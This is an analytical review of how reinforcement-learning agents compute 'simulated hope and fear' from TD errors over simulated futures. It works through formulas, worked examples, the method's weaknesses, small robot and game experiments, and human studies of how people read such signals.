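An agent that keeps the spread of possible returns can register both hope and fear in the same state and detect a rare disaster that a good average would hide. Simulation alone is not enough, because an agent that averages its rollouts misses the jam just as one that looks up V(s) does.

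Simulation also represents the event itself and can be revised more quickly. If the robot learns that a mechanic has repaired the lift and updates its world model, the jam disappears from its next rollouts. A stored distribution would still reflect the jam until more rides, or practice with the model, had corrected it. But a batch of 50 independent rollouts has about a 60% chance of missing an event that has a 1% probability in each, whereas Maggie's worst value would preserve a single bad experience indefinitely.

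Neither choice solves the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to every reward in an endless task shifts a stored distribution just as it shifts V(s). Measuring outcomes against what the agent expected does solve it. Simulated fear does this through the TD error, and a distributional agent could do it by subtracting the average from each possible return.

Simulated fear therefore differs from V(s) in three ways: it depends on extreme outcomes, it uses rollouts, and it measures outcomes relative to expectation. If it tracks danger better than V(s), the rollouts may not be the reason. A fairer baseline would be a distributional agent that compares its worst returns with its average return.

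## How are hope and fear computed from simulated futures?

The agent multiplies each future state's probability by the TD error of reaching that state. Simulated hope is the most positive of these products, and simulated fear is the most negative. Moerland and colleagues calculate both the probability and the TD error over paths that can be several steps long.

### The formulas term by term

The calculation starts with a path, a sequence of states and actions that leads from the current state s₀ to some state s′ in d steps. Its probability has two factors for each step:

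p(path) = π(s₀,a₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(s₁,a₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Here π(s₀,a₀) is the probability that the agent chooses action a₀ in state s₀, and P(s₁|s₀,a₀) is the world model's probability that s₁ follows.

The TD error of the path adds up the discounted rewards along the way and the discounted value of the state at the end, then subtracts the value of the current state:

δ(path) = [r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] + γᵈV(s′) − V(s₀)

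For a one-step path, this is the ordinary TD error. For a longer path, it equals the discounted sum of the one-step errors, because the values of the intermediate states cancel out. So a path has a large TD error only if something unexpected happens on it.

Suppose the delivery robot is in the hallway, one step before the lift that pays 10 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. The step to the lift costs 1, and γ = 0.9. The lift is worth 7, so the hallway is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3. If the robot always heads for the lift, the path that ends in a jam has a probability of 0.2 and a TD error of −1 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5.3 = −10.8. Their product is −2.16 in the hallway and −2.4 one step later, in front of the lift. Fear grows as the danger gets closer, here only because of discounting. If the robot sometimes turned back in the hallway, the jam would also be less probable from the hallway,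 so fear would rise more steeply.

Several paths may lead to the same state, so the agent adds up their products before it looks for the extremes:

H(s₀) = max over s′ of Σ [p(path) × δ(path)]⁺

F(s₀) = min over s′ of Σ [p(path) × δ(path)]⁻

The sum includes all paths that end in s′, up to a maximum length. The plus sign means that negative products count as zero, and the minus sign means that positive products count as zero. If no simulated future is worse than the agent expected, F is zero.

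The sum has two side effects. Each path has its own plus or minus sign, so one state can contribute to both hope and fear, for example if the robot might reach its charger by a short corridor or a long detour. The sum also covers paths of every length, so a state in which the agent stays for four steps counts four times. The "probability" of reaching such a state is really an expected number of visits, which can exceed 1. A terminal state, which ends the task, counts only once, so the formulas give extra weight to minor setbacks that last, compared with terminal disasters.

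### The algorithm

Checking every path quickly becomes impractical. In a small taxi-driving problem with six actions, Moerland and colleagues calculate that looking seven steps ahead would take more than 300,000 simulated paths, even without randomness. Their agent used 300, so they adapted a standard search method to pick the paths that matter.

The overall design comes from Dyna-2, a 2008 extension of Dyna that keeps one set of Q-values learned from real experience and another computed by simulating forward from the current state. After each real step, the 2016 agent uses its updated world model to recalculate the Q-value of the action it just took:

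Q(s,a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

R is the average reward recorded for that transition. This update replaces the old value with an average over every outcome the agent has recorded for that action, whereas an ordinary TD update only adjusts the old value.

To pass the change back to earlier states, the agent uses prioritized sweeping, a method that Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson published in 1993. The agent queues the state-action pairs that can lead to the changed state. A pair's priority is the probability that it leads there, times γ, times the size of the change in the state's value. Suppose the robot's first few jams lower the value of the lift from 10 to 7. Walking down the hallway always leads to the lift, so its priority is 1 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A turn in the lobby that leads there one time in ten has a priority of 0.27. The robot updates the hallway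 first, queues the pairs that lead to the hallway, and continues until it has used a fixed amount of computation.

### Searching for the worst case

The forward search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. *Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport* (2023) divides each round into four steps. The agent follows the existing tree down to its edge (selection), adds a new state (expansion), runs a rollout from there (simulation) and uses the result to update the estimates along the path it took (backup).

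The variant that Moerland and colleagues chose is Upper Confidence bounds for Trees (UCT), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. During selection, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q̄(s,a) + c √(ln B(s) / B(s,a))

Q̄ is the action's average result in the simulations so far, B(s) is the number of times the search has visited the state, and B(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) sets the constant c to √2. At that value, if the search has visited a state 100 times and tried one action 90 times and a second action 10 times, the bonuses are 0.32 and 0.96. The search will then choose the second action unless its average is more than 0.64 lower than the first's.

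That rule works well for planning, and Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that it converges to the best policy. But it is poor at finding threats, because the search soon stops visiting actions that turn out badly. Sources of hope are easier to find, because good outcomes tend to follow from actions the agent already favors.

Moerland and colleagues first replaced Q̄ in the rule with the stored Q-values, so that the search would stay close to what the agent actually does. Then, for a problem in which the agent walks along a cliff, they made the search ignore the rule and explore with probability 0.1. They report slightly better estimates of fear but do not show the data.

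This added randomness does not make the agent overestimate unlikely disasters. The search determines which paths the agent examines, but the behavioural policy and the world model still determine the weight of each path. Whenever the search tries a new action, the agent scores every next state that is possible under the model, including those the search did not draw. For example, once the search has tried a step onto slippery ground, the calculation includes even a 1% chance of slipping.

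If the world model and stored values are correct, an incomplete search can underestimate the fear of a state but not overestimate it. Positive products count as zero, so each further path either adds to the fear or leaves it unchanged. The search can likewise underestimate hope but not overestimate it, though the error is likely to be larger for fear because feared events are harder to find.

### One gamble in full

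A single gamble illustrates the definition. It gives a reward of +2 with probability 0.6, 0 with probability 0.3 and −8 with probability 0.1, and then the task ends. The agent knows these odds and always takes the gamble, so the stored value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.4.

| Outcome | Probability | TD error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.6 | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | −0.12 |
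| −8 | 0.1 | −8 − 0.4 = −8.4 | −0.84 |

So H = 0.96 and F = −0.84, and the agent can identify the event behind each. If hope and fear were the stored value, the agent would have a mild hope of 0.4 and no fear. The new definition clearly does better on this example, but small changes to the gamble reveal some less desirable behaviour.

### Hope and fear tend to balance

The three products in the table add up to zero. This always happens when the stored values have converged and the agent acts greedily, because V is then the probability-weighted average of the outcomes, so the weighted deviations from it cancel.

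If there are only two possible outcomes, hope and fear are equal in size. For outcomes x and y with probabilities p and 1 − p, both have the size p(1 − p) times the gap between x and y. For example, if an agent has a 1% risk of losing 100 and nothing happens otherwise, the expected value V is −1, fear is 0.01 × −99 = −0.99, and hope is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100 gives the same two numbers. The agent fears a loss in the first case and a missed prize in the second, but the sizes of hope and fear only measure how spread out the outcomes are, so they do not distinguish a threat from an opportunity.

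With three or more outcomes, the two signals can differ, but not necessarily for a good reason. In the gamble above, hope is larger than fear only because there is one good state and two bad ones. The negative products add up to −0.96, but F includes only the one with the larger magnitude.

The balance also depends on V being up to date. Suppose a lucky run had left the agent with a stored value of 1.5 for the gamble, although its model had the right odds. The products would be 0.30, −0.45 and −0.95, so hope would be much too low and fear somewhat too high. The design uses prioritized sweeping largely to prevent such errors.

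Exploration shifts the sum toward fear because the agent calculates V as though it will always take the best action, while the path probabilities include its random actions. Suppose the agent could also press a button that gives a reward of −50, and that it follows an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1. It then presses the button 5% of the time. V is still 0.4, so the product for the button is 0.05 × (−50 − 0.4) = −2.52. The product for the −8 outcome is about −0.80, so the agent's largest fear is that it will press the button at random.

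One possible fix is to calculate V for the policy the agent actually follows, including its random actions. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, define TD errors similarly, using the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. But they use the errors to show a human teacher when a robot has learned something, by averaging the absolute size of the last few, with no forward simulation. In the button example, including the random actions lowers V to 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 50 = −2.12. The products again add up to zero, but the button's product is still −2.39, so the agent still fears its own random actions.

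A designer can remove that fear only by changing the policy in the path probabilities. With a softmax policy, for example, the agent would usually have almost no chance of pressing the button. Moerland and colleagues consider such policies more realistic for social robots, though they need careful tuning. But in *Human perception of an adaptive agent's fear*, Dai (2019) asked 237 people to evaluate different calculations and found that an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 and a long horizon gave plausible fear.

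The better choice probably depends on what the signal is for. If a robot presses a disastrous button 5% of the time because it is exploring, a large fear signal is an accurate warning to anyone nearby. But it is a poor description of the task, because the danger would disappear if the robot stopped exploring. Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, lists factors whose effect on such signals is still unknown, including whether the agent learns about the best policy or the one it is using.

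### Adding a constant changes nothing, unless the task can end

If every outcome of the gamble gave 10 more reward, the stored value would rise from 0.4 to 10.4. The three TD errors would stay the same, and so would H and F.

The shift also cancels over longer paths if the task never ends. In the endless task with γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raised every value by 10. Over a two-step path, the increase in rewards adds 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the increase in the final value adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the increase in the starting value subtracts 10, so the total change is zero.

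Relative sizes still matter, since multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies hope and fear by 10 as well.

The result can fail in tasks that end. Murphy defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with a reward of 0. The constant is not added there, so a path that ends early collects it fewer times. Suppose all rewards are zero and the task is equally likely to end after one step or after three. The agent has nothing to hope for or fear. Now add 1 to the reward for every step, with γ = 0.9. The short path is worth 1 and the long one 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, for an average of 1.855. Ending early has a product of 0.5 × (1 − 1.855) = −0.43, so the agent fears it. If the designer had subtracted 1 instead, the agent would hope for an early end just as strongly.

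The small penalty that many designers impose at every step can decide which events the agent hopes for and which it fears. It can also change the task. *Reward Centering* (2024) warns that subtracting a constant from the rewards may alter a task that ends, and gives an example in which all policies become equally good.

A designer could restore the property by also adding the constant at every step in the terminal state, forever. This amounts to choosing a value for the end of the task and keeping it fixed relative to the value of everything else. The usual choice of zero may be reasonable when the task ends with a finished delivery, but it is a substantial assumption when the task ends because the robot has been destroyed.

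### A certain harm produces no fear

If the gamble always gives a reward of −8, the stored value is also −8, so the TD error and the fear are both zero. The older definition does better here because, under it, a stored value of −8 would count as strong fear.

Broekens accepts that, in his account, an imagined event causes no fear if the values of the states leading up to it already fully reflect it, for instance because a habit has formed.

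The problem begins well before certainty. If an agent loses 8 with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, its fear is −8 × p × (1 − p):

| Probability of losing 8 | Stored value | Simulated fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −7.2 | −0.72 |
| 1 | −8 | 0 |

Fear is strongest at a 50% chance of harm and then declines, so a 90% chance counts as no more frightening than a 10% chance. In Reisenzein's theory, where desire does not depend on expectation, fear would keep growing until the person was certain of the harm, and then turn into unhappiness. The agent has no equivalent of that unhappiness. When the expected harm arrives, the TD error is still zero, so there is no distress then either. The agent registers the harm only once, when its prospects get worse.

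This seriously limits fear's use as a warning signal. A human supervisor who could still step in would see the signal fade as the robot became unable to avoid disaster. This is also a doubtful model of human fear, because people can dread a harm they are sure will happen.

One possible fix is to compare outcomes with something other than V. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (2026) combines expected utility with the distance between the agent's situation and its goal. That distance does not shrink just because the agent expects it. If simulated fear were measured from a fixed reference point of 0, a guaranteed loss of 8 would score −8.

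But this brings back the problem of the arbitrary zero. If a signal depends only on the spread of outcomes from the current state, adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it, so it has the same value for a guaranteed −8 as for a guaranteed 0. Any formula for such a signal would need an outside point of comparison to distinguish the two.

The agent's own average results could serve as that point. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes subtracting the average reward per step, r̄, from a state's value in the form V(s) − r̄/(1 − γ). Adding a constant to every reward leaves this difference unchanged because both terms rise equally. The difference would be negative wherever the agent's prospects are worse than usual, even if it knows exactly what is coming. However, *Reward Centering* notes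 that the technique does not directly apply to tasks that end, such as the Delft group's test problems. An agent for which things always went badly would also have a low average, so this measure would show little fear.

### Splitting a disaster hides it

The loss of 8 in the original gamble could instead happen in ten different ways, each with a probability of 0.01. For example, the robot might get stuck on any of ten floors, and its world model might treat each floor as a separate state. The stored value would still be 0.4, and the total chance of losing 8 would still be 10%.

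Each of the ten states now has a product of 0.01 × −8.4 = −0.084, so the most negative product is the −0.12 for getting nothing. F shrinks from −0.84 to −0.12, and the agent "fears" an outcome of zero even though a loss of 8 is just as likely as before. Dividing the loss into eight equally likely states would be enough to cause the switch. H stays at 0.96, so the agent also looks far more hopeful than afraid.

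This seems to be the most damaging of the four problems because it affects the explanation of the fear as well as its strength. The agent would identify the wrong event as the one it fears.

Merging states can have the opposite effect. If the world model did not distinguish between getting nothing and losing 8, their products would add up to −0.96, and fear would be stronger than in the original gamble. So F depends partly on how finely the model divides the world into states. In a small grid, a designer can check whether the division is sensible. But a robot that receives camera images may never see exactly the same image twice, so almost every individual state would have a tiny probability and an even smaller share of the fear. Moerland and colleagues say their method is in theory just as applicable to large domains if a learned function replaces the tables. The search might carry over,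 but the minimum over individual states would mean little without some way to group them.

The group ran into a similar problem in early versions of the cliff task. An agent some distance from the edge feared taking a step back, which was likely but only slightly bad, even though its search had already found the cliff. The researchers concluded that they had not made the fall bad enough compared with an ordinary step. They settled on a ratio of 1,000 to 1, which they still call debatable.

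Harsher penalties solve only part of the problem. If the worst outcome of the gamble were −80 instead of −8, V would fall to −6.8, and getting nothing would be a pleasant surprise. Each of the ten disaster states would have a product of −0.73, so the agent would again fear the disaster. But dividing the disaster into 100 states would reduce the fear to −0.07. The harsher penalty corrects the ranking in this case, but the strength of the fear still depends on how many states the disaster is divided into.

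A more direct solution would be to add up all the negative products. In the gamble, this gives −0.96 however the states are divided. But if the agent is greedy and its values have settled, the positive products must add up to 0.96. Hope and fear would then always be equal in size, and an observer would learn no more from seeing both than from seeing one.

The agent could instead group states into events, so that ten kinds of jam count as one. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes a search that records whether each rollout reached a goal state and passes that result back up the tree to guide where it grows next. If any kind of jam counted as a "goal", this search could look for jams. The resulting fear would also be easy to explain to people. But somebody would have to define the events or train a system to recognize them, and a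 disaster that nobody had thought of would still be split across separate states.

An agent that groups futures by how badly they turn out doesn't need to define events. For example, the conditional value at risk for the worst 10% of the gamble is −8 whether the loss occupies one state or ten. The agent could still inspect the rollouts in that worst 10% to find out what went wrong.

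## What happened when agents were given these signals?

Moerland and colleagues tried their method in three small simulated worlds: a taxi service, a walk along a cliff and a simplified game of Pacman. The signals mostly rose and fell in sensible places, but only the researchers judged what was sensible. In later studies, researchers showed similar signals to other people, with mixed results.

### A taxi that needs a failure before it can hope

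The taxi starts each trip at a random place on a small grid, picks up a passenger at one fixed location and delivers them to another. A successful drop-off gives a reward of +1 and ends the trip. But 30% of drop-offs fail, which gives a reward of −0.1, and the taxi has to try again. All other actions give a reward of −0.01. Before each action, the agent runs 300 rollouts of up to seven steps.

The taxi made its first delivery after about 400 steps. It had shown no hope before then because it had never encountered anything better than its starting values of zero, and it still showed none after the delivery. Hope first appeared around step 500, when a drop-off failed, and from then on it rose whenever the taxi approached its destination.

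The method produces no hope for an outcome the agent fully expects, so there was none for a successful drop-off until one had failed, because the world model gave success a probability of 1. If γ is 0.9, then once the model has learned the correct probabilities, being at the destination with the passenger has a value of about 0.92. A success is then 0.08 better than expected, so hope one step ahead is 0.7 × 0.08, or about 0.06, which is small because a failure only delays the reward. Since there are only two possible outcomes, fear of a failed drop-off should be equally strong, but the researchers discuss only hope in this task.

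Moerland and colleagues interpret the early absence of hope as the calm of an agent that seems to have mastered its task. It also reflects overconfidence. After a single delivery, an agent that works from raw counts treats success as certain. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would put the chance at two in three. Overconfidence matters more for fear, because an agent that has never fallen off a cliff gives the fall a probability of zero. Moerland and colleagues acknowledge that their agent needs a way to measure its model's uncertainty, and suggest the "Knows What It Knows" framework, in which a learner must admit when it cannot make a reliable prediction.

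The taxi's hope also depended on how often it explored. An agent that explored 5% of the time was more hopeful than one that explored 20% of the time. If only one of the six actions is best at each step, the first agent has a 74% chance of choosing the best action seven times in a row, and the second has a 28% chance. Neither agent had any hope of a delivery from the two corners farthest from the destination, because they were eight steps away and the rollouts stopped at seven.

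### Finding a cliff that the agent avoids

The second task required searching for a threat that the agent normally avoids, which is the harder kind of search. The agent walks from a start to a goal, and the shortest route runs along an edge that it can fall off. It receives a reward of −1 for falling, 0.02 for reaching the goal, and −0.001 for each ordinary step. An agent that steps beside the edge slips in each of the four directions with probability 0.01, so the best route keeps to the middle row.

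With 100 rollouts of depth 4, the agent detected the cliff from every distance tested, one to four steps away. With 15 rollouts of depth 4, or 100 of depth 2, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four steps away. More rollouts would help at depth 4 but not at depth 2, because a two-step search cannot reach an edge three steps away.

The group compared these settings with one another but not with a known correct answer. Four actions over four steps give only 256 action sequences, so the researchers could have evaluated every one, accounting for slips, and measured how far each search fell short of the correct answer.

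### How the agent's policy shapes its fear

The researchers also compared behavioural policies in the cliff task. An ε-greedy agent's fear rose steeply at the edge, because it might step off at random. A softmax agent gives that step almost no probability, but it gives some to stepping onto the slippery ground, so its fear was higher at a distance.

A simplified calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose the ε-greedy agent has ε = 0.1, so it takes each of its three non-preferred actions 2.5% of the time. Suppose the softmax agent weights each action by e raised to the power of 10 times its Q-value. An action that is worse by 1, such as jumping off, is then about 22,000 times less likely than the best one. An action that is worse by 0.01, such as stepping onto the slippery ground, is still 90% as likely. Counting only the shortest path and ignoring discounting, the products of probability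 and TD error for the fall are roughly:

| | Two steps from the cliff | On the slippery ground beside it |
|---|---|---|
| **ε-greedy** | −0.0009 | −0.034 |
| **Softmax** | −0.0023 | −0.010 |

The softmax agent shows fear earlier, while still at a distance from the slippery ground, because it is quite likely to wander onto it, not because it has more foresight. With a multiplier of 10, the agent barely distinguishes a step toward the goal from a step away, as the two differ by only about 0.002. With a much larger multiplier, it would avoid the slippery ground almost completely, and most of its fear at a distance would disappear.

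Another weakness of the group's published curves for the two policies is that they are averages of 100 searches with only 18 rollouts each, close to the 15 that sometimes missed the cliff. At longer distances, the curves may therefore reflect both how strong the fear was and how often the search found the cliff.

The simplified example also helps explain why the group's early agents feared a step back more than the fall. Three steps from the cliff, the ε-greedy agent's product for falling is only about −0.00002. A random step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, for a loss of 0.002, and has a probability of 2.5%, so its product is −0.00005. In this example, the agent therefore fears the step back more than the fall even at the final ratio of 1,000 to 1. The group's final agent still detected the cliff from four steps away, so its conditions must have been more favourable. But each extra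 random step makes the fall 40 times less likely here, so no fixed penalty would make the fall the greater fear at every distance. The early agents' behaviour therefore seems to be due at least as much to the product rule as to the mild penalty that the group used at first.

### Pacman and the ghost around the corner

In the third task, Pacman starts at the top of a small maze and tries to reach a "power pellet" in the centre. A ghost starts at the pellet and moves toward Pacman 80% of the time and at random otherwise. The reward is +1 for reaching the pellet and −1 for being caught, and either event ends the game. Pacman can tell whether the ghost is along the corridor in each of the four directions, but not how far away it is. The agent trained for 100,000 steps, with its exploration rate falling from 100% to 5% over the first 30,000.

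Pacman's uncertainty comes partly from not knowing where the ghost is, whereas the taxi's drop-off fails by chance. The method treats both as probabilities in the world model, which suits belief-desire theory, in which a belief is a person's own estimate.

When Pacman saw a ghost below it in a corridor, an ε-greedy policy produced the most fear near the bottom, where the ghost had to be very close. A softmax policy produced relatively less fear there, because Pacman would almost certainly run upward. Fear with this policy was relatively stronger higher in the corridor, where up and down looked about equally good because going down might let Pacman cross to the other side of the maze.

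With no ghost in sight, Pacman feared capture almost everywhere, especially just before corners. This fear fell as it approached the pellet. Hope was also strongest just before corners, where Pacman might step around and still see no ghost. It was weak beside the pellet, although the researchers had expected it to grow as Pacman got closer.

Hope and fear both peaked before corners because that is where Pacman learns something new about its prospects. Suppose a corner hides the ghost half the time, and Pacman's position is worth −0.6 if the ghost is there and +0.6 if it is not. The current value is 0, so hope is 0.3 and fear is −0.3. Now suppose Pacman is beside the pellet, with a 98% chance of winning and a 2% chance of being caught. Hope and fear both shrink to a magnitude of about 0.04, although this is the best position in the maze. The signals therefore mark where the agent's prospects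 could change, which is not necessarily where the danger or promise is greatest.

Moerland and colleagues conclude that the unexpected hope pattern illustrates that the signals are plausible, because Pacman had found the places where things might get better or worse. This fairly describes what the formulas compute, but it is a weak test because hope beside the pellet would also have counted as plausible. The test would have been stronger if they had specified the expected pattern in advance.

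### Missing comparisons

None of the three experiments compared simulated fear with a stored value. The group criticizes Maggie, the robot that remembers the worst value of each action, but did not test that criticism. It objects that a Q-value averages over outcomes and that Maggie cannot anticipate a feared event until one step before it. The first objection applies more to an ordinary Q-value than to Maggie's, which keeps a minimum. A direct comparison would have been easy, since the 2016 agent already stores V(s) for every state.

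The group also did not measure accuracy, for example by checking whether states with stronger fear led to more falls or captures. All three worlds were small enough for the agent to keep a separate table entry for every state and action, and the researchers say they cannot claim the method carries over directly to social agents with large state spaces.

They also did not report whether fear fades with safe experience. Broekens later wrote that an agent learning to walk a slippery slope should always have some fear, but less after each successful passage. The formula should produce this. If an agent falls once in its first 10 passages and then completes 90 safely, its estimated risk drops from 10% to 1%. If a fall gives a reward of −1 and there are no other rewards, fear would weaken from −0.09 to about −0.01 and never reach zero. But the experimenter would have to keep the agent crossing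 the slope, because agents stop learning about dangers they avoid. Hilpert and colleagues observed this in a simulated cleaning robot that lost a point whenever it broke a vase. Its learning signal faded across most of the grid but stayed high at the vases, which the robot had learned to avoid before its values there had settled.

No one seems to have published a replication of the three experiments as of late 2026. Broekens complained in 2017 that the field had no shared test problems and that researchers kept inventing similar ones without first replicating each other's results. Some later work used no rollouts. In *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023) predicted people's emotions in short written scenarios from four quantities, such as how sudden an event is and how much power the person has to influence the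 outcome. Their model uses the TD error of an event that has already happened.

### Can people understand the signals?

A robot's display of fear is useful to the people around it only if they can interpret it. Dai's 237 participants found ε-greedy fear plausible, and Dai concluded that people could understand the simulated fear "when properly expressed". This is the best direct evidence that the signal looks like fear to outsiders, but a plausible signal could still misrepresent the danger. Dai and Broekens (2021) returned to the subject in a workshop paper, *Simulating Fear as Anticipation of Temporal Differences*.

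Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such signals help someone teaching a robot. They had 61 adults teach a small humanoid robot, a NAO, the meaning of three colours. The robot asked for a colour, changed its eyes to red, green or blue, and asked whether it had chosen correctly. One group's robot showed no emotions. Another group's expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and short phrases, such as "This is a bit scary for me". A third group's did the same and also named the colour it was hopeful or afraid about.

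The robot used a simplified calculation of hope and fear. For each of the three colours the teacher might request, it simulated its preferred response and computed the TD error. It then took the error with the largest absolute value and expressed hope if that error was above 0.2 or fear if it was below −0.2. It did not weight the errors by probability and could not express hope and fear together, so this was not a full test of the 2016 formulas.

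The emotions made almost no difference. The robots learned equally fast, and the teachers chose colours in much the same way. People rated the emotional robot more novel than the neutral one (3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). Only this difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for comparing three groups. They had tested nearly 20 measures, so chance could easily produce one such result.

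Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that emotional expressions based on reinforcement learning neither help nor hurt in simple tasks. But with about 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. They also cite two earlier studies of robots that expressed emotions based on TD errors. One was inconclusive about whether the expressions made the robot easier to understand, and the other found a slight improvement.

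The paper's explanation for the lack of effect is convincing. The task was simple enough for teachers to follow without help. They also had no use for the information, since a robot that is afraid of being asked for green still has to learn green. And because the teacher chose every colour, the robot never moved towards a bad outcome on its own, so the teacher had no reason to stop it.

Conveying the strength of fear may also be difficult. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), 55 people compared pairs of robot movements that differed in one feature. When one robot approached with greater acceleration, 49 people judged it more confident and one chose the other. But when one robot shivered more strongly, 30 judged both equally fearful and only 14 chose the stronger shiver. The fear did not come from reinforcement learning, but a robot that shivered in proportion to F(s) would face the same problem.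 It might do better to state what it fears and how likely that is.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens recommend that future experiments use a more complex task, in which the robot acts partly on its own and the teacher uses its emotions to decide how to help. They suggest counting how often the teacher intervenes constructively, such as by steering a frightened robot away from danger. That would test the signal's usefulness much more directly than ratings of plausibility. In November 2026, Hilpert and colleagues still described the use of such signals to explain a robot to its teacher as largely unexplored.

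## Does simulated fear track real danger better than stored values?

No one seems to have published a direct comparison of simulated fear and a stored value in the same agent. The best available evidence comes from the formulas themselves, experiments on agents in changing environments, and a recent study of robots that check their movements in a simulator. This evidence suggests that a good world model helps an agent notice new danger quickly, but that the fear formula reduces this advantage.

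### What good tracking would require

A fear signal tracks danger if its strength matches the true probability and severity of harm under the agent's own policy. The policy matters because an open lift shaft is a serious danger to a robot that explores at random but almost no danger to one that never goes near it. The signal should also respond soon after a danger appears or disappears, raise few false alarms and identify the right cause.

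When danger is rare, even a fairly accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 state in 100 is dangerous, and the signal goes off in 90% of dangerous states and 5% of safe ones. Among 10,000 states, it goes off in 90 dangerous states and 495 safe ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

A signal can also meet one criterion and fail another. The worst value that the robot Maggie stored for Alvaro reflected his occasional blows, but it could never have shown that he had stopped. V(s) mixes harm with reward, so it is fairer to compare simulated fear with a stored signal that keeps bad outcomes separate, such as a learned return distribution.

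### How fast news travels

Suppose the delivery robot regularly walks down a corridor of five states and leaves through a door after state 5. Every step has always given a reward of 0, so all five stored values are 0. Then the last step, through the door, starts to give a reward of −10 every time. The robot has no other route, and we ignore discounting.

One-step TD learning moves each state's value toward the value of the next state. On the first bad trip, only state 5 changes, because its value was still 0 when the robot arrived there from state 4. State 4 changes on the second trip, state 3 on the third, and so on. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored values are:

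| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After 1 bad trip** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| **After 3 bad trips** | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | −5 | −8.75 |
| **After 5 bad trips** | −0.31 | −1.88 | −5 | −8.13 | −9.69 |
| **Correct value** | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of state 1 after five bad trips is only −0.0001, and it takes 47 trips to get halfway to −10.

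An agent with a corrected world model doesn't need these extra trips. A five-step rollout from state 1 ends with the loss of 10. If the stored value of state 1 is still 0, simulated fear is −10 before the robot takes a step.

This comparison overstates simulation's advantage in several ways. Part of the delay occurs only with one-step learning. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method that carries each error back along the path the agent has just taken, would lower all five values on the first bad trip. But it could not lower the value of a side passage that leads into the corridor until the robot next used that passage, whereas a model-based agent can work out the lower value without going there.

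It can do so without rollouts, however. Prioritized sweeping, which the 2016 agent runs after every step, could start at the door and update all five stored values before the next trip. So the speed comes from having a model, which can also be used to update stored values quickly. Rollouts have an advantage when the world is too large to sweep, because they concentrate computation on futures that start from the agent's current state.

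The example also assumes that the agent's model has already been corrected. The 2016 agent estimates probabilities from counts. If it had left safely 90 times before the change, the first bad trip would raise its estimate of the probability of harm to only 1 in 91. The agent would need 90 bad trips to raise the estimate to one half, almost twice as many as the plain TD learner needs to bring state 1 halfway to its correct value. A model that gives recent experience more weight would learn faster but forget rare events sooner.

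### When the model itself is out of date

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents that learn of a change in one place adjust their behavior in places they have not revisited. It simplified a test from *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which resembles the tasks neuroscientists use to tell model-based from model-free learning in animals and people. The world has two exits, with rewards of 4 and 2, and agents learn to head for the first from almost everywhere. The first exit's reward then drops to 1, and the agents train only in a small zone around it that they cannot leave without ending the episode. The researchers then start the agents all over the world and check whether they head for the other exit.

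In a small grid, an agent with a one-step model passed the test by updating the values of randomly chosen states. Sarsa(λ) failed and kept going to the old exit. Two other model-based agents earned even less, because they mostly moved back and forth between the exits. One updated only the value of its current state, so what it learned inside the zone didn't change the values of states outside it. The other used a model that predicted two steps ahead, so its predictions depended on its past behavior. A simulated-fear agent that learned multi-step predictions would have the same problem, because it would weight futures by how it had acted before.

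PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn neural world models, also failed. Such agents train their models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that still contains the old rewards. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the exit that now paid 1. With a small buffer, it predicted that reward correctly but forgot the reward at the other exit. Deleting old samples only near new ones let both agents adapt. But these tasks were easy to explore, and only their rewards changed.

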